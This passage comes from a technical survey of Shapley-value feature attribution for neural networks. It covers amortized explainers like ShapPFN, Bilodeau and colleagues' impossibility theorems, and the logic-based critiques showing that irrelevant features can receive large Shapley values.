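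The structure-only results show that an additive output alone does not ensure accurate Shapley values. Predictions were only slightly worse, but $R^2$ was negative on three of the 14 datasets, which means that giving every feature the average reference value would have been a better estimate. Ordinary training does not favour one way of splitting the output among the features over another, so the network can learn any split that gives good predictions. The Shapley loss constrains the split by testing what the network outputs when features are absent.

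On the eight datasets used for tuning, raising the weight of the Shapley loss from 1 to 10 lowered the AUC from 0.829 to 0.798 and left the cosine similarity at 0.979. At a weight of 50, both fell. This would be consistent with the loss suppressing useful interactions, but the heavier weight may also just make training harder.

On average, ShapPFN produced its predictions and attributions for 50 records in 0.06 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds. Two slow datasets account for most of Kernel SHAP's average, and its median time was about two minutes. Pretraining took 3,000 seconds instead of 250, but only has to happen once.

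The agreement with Kernel SHAP was measured only on tables with at most 11 columns, because Kernel SHAP was too slow for larger ones. Kernel SHAP is also an estimator, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the distance from exact Shapley values. An exact comparison would have been feasible, since ten features have only 1,024 coalitions. The lack of a comparison on larger tables is the more important gap. The artificial tables used for pretraining had two to five features, while some tables in the prediction tests had more than 70 columns. ViaSHAP's agreement was worst on the dataset with the most features, 220, where $R^2$ was 0.33.

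## 2022 to 2026: what attributions that satisfy the axioms can fail to show

Networks such as ViaSHAP and ShapPFN are trained to produce attributions close to exact Shapley values. Most people want these values to help answer another question, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a hospital's X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. Even exact Shapley values can lead to wrong answers to such questions.

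### A test of what attributions reveal

In the running example, raising feature 3 always raises the output, yet its attribution at the input (1, 1, 0) is zero, or −0.5 if the reference value is 0.5. Both attributions satisfy the axioms, but a user could take the first to mean that the feature has no effect and the second to mean that its effect is negative.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. In their setup, a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value and the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attributions.

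A test is any rule $h$ that turns the attributions $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which the first hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues score a test by its worst case in each set:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

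A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which sum to 1. A useful test must have a sum greater than 1.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is local accuracy with the constant set to the model's average output over the references. Linearity here is weaker than the Shapley axiom and only requires that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions under mild smoothness assumptions, and so do Shapley values with fixed references or marginal averages.

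Some of the references must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. When all these conditions hold, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for every complete and linear method and every test.

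### Three functions with the same attribution

Functions of a single feature are enough to show why. Suppose the input is 1, the reference value is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | rises |
| $1.25x - 1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ | 0 | 1 | constant |
| $1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ | 0 | 1 | falls |

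Completeness alone requires an attribution of 1 for all three functions, so no test based on the attribution can distinguish them. If a test rejects "the output rises" with probability $p$ when it receives an attribution of 1, the first function limits its specificity to $1 - p$ and the third limits its sensitivity to $p$. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1.

The general proof builds such functions for any pair of behaviours. Each function has the required behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues outside it as a straight line, whose slope is chosen so that the average output for the references gives the desired attribution. If the model has other features, the function ignores them, so they get zero attribution, and by linearity the remaining feature keeps the attribution it would have alone. Because changing the slope can produce any attribution, two models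 can also behave identically near the input and have completely different attributions.

Because a worst-case result could depend on rare models, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the functions $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose $n = 2$, and half the reference records are −0.8 and half are 0.8. If $a = 1$, the output is 0 and the average output over the references is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64 although the slope is +1. The two have opposite signs for about 31% of these functions. The paper gives a range of 25% to 50% for the whole family, but its proof assumes that the references average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. Without that condition, the share can be much smaller. For $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0.8, it is about 2%.

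### Experiments on trained networks

Trained networks might be better behaved than functions built for a proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They took 20 test inputs per dataset and made 20 copies of each input for every feature they tested, moving that feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. Running the networks on these copies gave the correct answers to two questions:

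- Recourse: is the average output higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does for 80% of comparable changes?

The researchers simulated the user with a simple rule. For recourse, the answer was yes if the attribution was above a threshold, and for spurious features, it was yes if the attribution's absolute value was above the threshold. They tried 40 thresholds.

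SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, so completeness and linearity alone can't explain the failure there.

The recourse test is also harder on SHAP than necessary, because it treats the sign of an attribution as the sign of a slope. This rule can fail even for a linear model, where the attribution is $w_j(x_j - r_j)$. A feature below its reference value gets a negative attribution when raising it would raise the output, although dividing the attribution by $x_j - r_j$ gives the correct slope. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference, which keeps $x_j - r_j$ from being negative, than with zero,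 which was the average for the tables. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because it matches how other researchers had used attributions. The test is fair to that practice, but it doesn't measure how much a more careful reader could learn.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In their experiment, finding the correct answer for one feature took 20 runs of the network, while their SHAP estimates for tabular data averaged over 100 records and 500 coalitions, which could take up to 50,000 runs.

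They also prove a guarantee for spurious features. Suppose that the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that somewhere within a range of width $\delta$ it departs from its usual value by $\varepsilon$. The departure can't vanish suddenly, so it extends at least $\varepsilon/L$ to each side of that point. A randomly chosen point in the range therefore detects it with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and $n$ points detect it with probability at least

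$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

(At the edge of the range, the departure extends to one side only, so each point's chance of detecting it can be half as large.) With $L = 1$, a departure of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each point has a 40% chance, and five points detect the change 92% of the time. If the output doesn't depend on the feature, the test gives no false positives.

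The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a similar change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. Direct queries also require someone to have a question in mind, but people often look at attributions to find out what to ask.

### Which references and networks avoid the problem

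The theorem doesn't apply if all the references lie within the neighbourhood. In the running example, replacing the reference (0, 0, 0) with (0.9, 0.9, 0) changes the Shapley values at (1, 1, 0) from (3.5, 1.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.3, 0). The first two values are now the network's slopes for features 1 and 2 (5 and 3) multiplied by the distance of 0.1. A nearby reference therefore makes the attributions informative about small changes, though feature 3 still gets zero because its value is the same in the input and the reference.

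A distant reference suits questions about the total difference between two inputs, such as an applicant and an average borrower. Even then, a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of changing one feature. In the running example, returning feature 1 to zero lowers the output by 5, although the feature's attribution is 3.5.

Limiting interactions doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof uses functions of a single feature. Neural additive models and Shallow ShapNets can both represent the three functions in the table. Additive models do have the advantage that one can plot each feature's function and read its behaviour from the curve. Polynomial networks such as APEX fall outside the theorem's richness condition, but their attributions can still mislead. For example, the function $x^2 - x$ has an attribution of zero at the input 1 with a reference of 0, but its slope at that input is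 1.

Networks without biases avoid the problem for very small changes. Their integrated gradients equal each feature's value times its slope, so dividing by the value gives the slope for any nonzero feature. This works because their outputs can't bend freely between the reference and the input, a restriction that also limits what the networks can learn.

The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but haven't proved one. Nor does it cover features with only two values, such as whether a clinical trial applies an eligibility criterion. It therefore doesn't directly apply to a clinical-trial study they criticise, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain criteria had no effect. That inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can get zero when its positive and negative effects cancel.

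The theorem concerns what completeness and linearity fail to guarantee. Several attribution methods satisfy both properties, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Features that can't change the classification

A second line of criticism comes from researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from sufficient sets of features, meaning sets that, when fixed at their actual values, keep the class the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

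Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 0 at the input (0, 0, 0, 0).

Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at zero guarantees this output whatever feature 1 is. No other minimal set does, so features 2, 3 and 4 are relevant and feature 1 is irrelevant. Now define a coalition's value as the average output over all values of the absent features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. Features 2, 3 and 4 play identical roles, so only the number of them present matters:

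| How many of features 2, 3 and 4 are present | Value without feature 1 | Value with feature 1 | Feature 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 1 is equally likely to come after none, one, two or all three of the others. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.120 for each of the other three. Feature 1, the irrelevant feature, has the largest attribution in absolute value.

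The result isn't specific to averages. With fixed reference values of 1, feature 1 gets 1/4 and the others get −1/12 each.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features, at all 16 inputs. Their counts give these rates:

| What happens | Functions with at least one such input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
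| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.16% |

They emphasise the rates for functions, which look more alarming than the rates for inputs. Neither set measures how often the problem occurs in trained models, which are unlike functions picked at random from a complete list. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features above four, so the problem isn't limited to small cases.

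The problem also occurs in regression models. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), the value of feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1/4. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if $x_2$ is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if $x_2$ is known to be 1, and the two effects cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous function with the same pattern.

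### Do the examples refute Shapley values?

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the four-feature example, feature 1 isn't a null player, because it determines the output whenever exactly one of the other features is 1. Knowing that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so its positive attribution correctly describes its effect on the average. But feature 1 can't change the class when the other three features stay at zero.

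*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because Shapley values can give zero to a feature that is crucial to the prediction. It also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. "No influence" is ambiguous here. The claim is true if it means that the feature never changes the value of any coalition, but not if it means only that the feature can't change the class at this input. The examples refute the second reading, which many users probably have in mind, but they don't contradict the axioms.

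Relevance is also a limited measure of importance. It treats every combination of feature values as possible, however unlikely, and it doesn't distinguish a feature that usually decides the class from one that matters in a single rare case. Marques-Silva and Huang warn that Shapley rankings will mislead decision-makers, but their evidence comes from analyzing functions, not from observing people's decisions.

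Others defend SHAP by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence based on discoveries made with SHAP and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions based on SHAP to be reassessed. That seems reasonable for conclusions about which features could have changed a decision, but the same objection doesn't apply to conclusions about how features shift the average output.

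### Changing what the coalitions earn

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. The later papers are more specific. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues had already proposed a replacement in 2024:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

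In the four-feature example, a coalition now has value 1 only if it contains features 2, 3 and 4. This is a unanimity game, so those features get 1/3 each and feature 1 gets zero. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for classes with no numerical order, because it depends only on whether the class stays the same.

Values with these guarantees can be much harder to compute. For some logic circuits, the usual Shapley values take polynomial time, while computing the new ones is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a value function that is easier to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 rankings, and the easier function never did. But for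 a classifier with only two classes, this function can change only the signs of the usual Shapley values, so feature 1 would still come first in the four-feature example.

The 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the stricter version by sampling. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a coalition is sufficient, so it can miss an exception outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect agreement). They report "essentially no correlation", but the average score ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris flower data. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is more useful, since the two programs measure different things.

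With the new value function, Shapley values lose much of what made them attractive for networks. The attributions always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the model's output. None of them can be negative, so they don't show which features lowered the output. They also can't be added across the parts of a network, because whether a coalition guarantees each of two outputs doesn't determine whether it guarantees their sum.

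Attributions can also fail to show how much each feature affects the output. In the model $100x_1 + x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1, guaranteeing the exact output requires fixing both features, so each gets 1/2. If changes of up to 1 are ignored, fixing feature 1 is enough, so it gets all the credit. The choice of tolerance then matters as much as the choice of reference did earlier.
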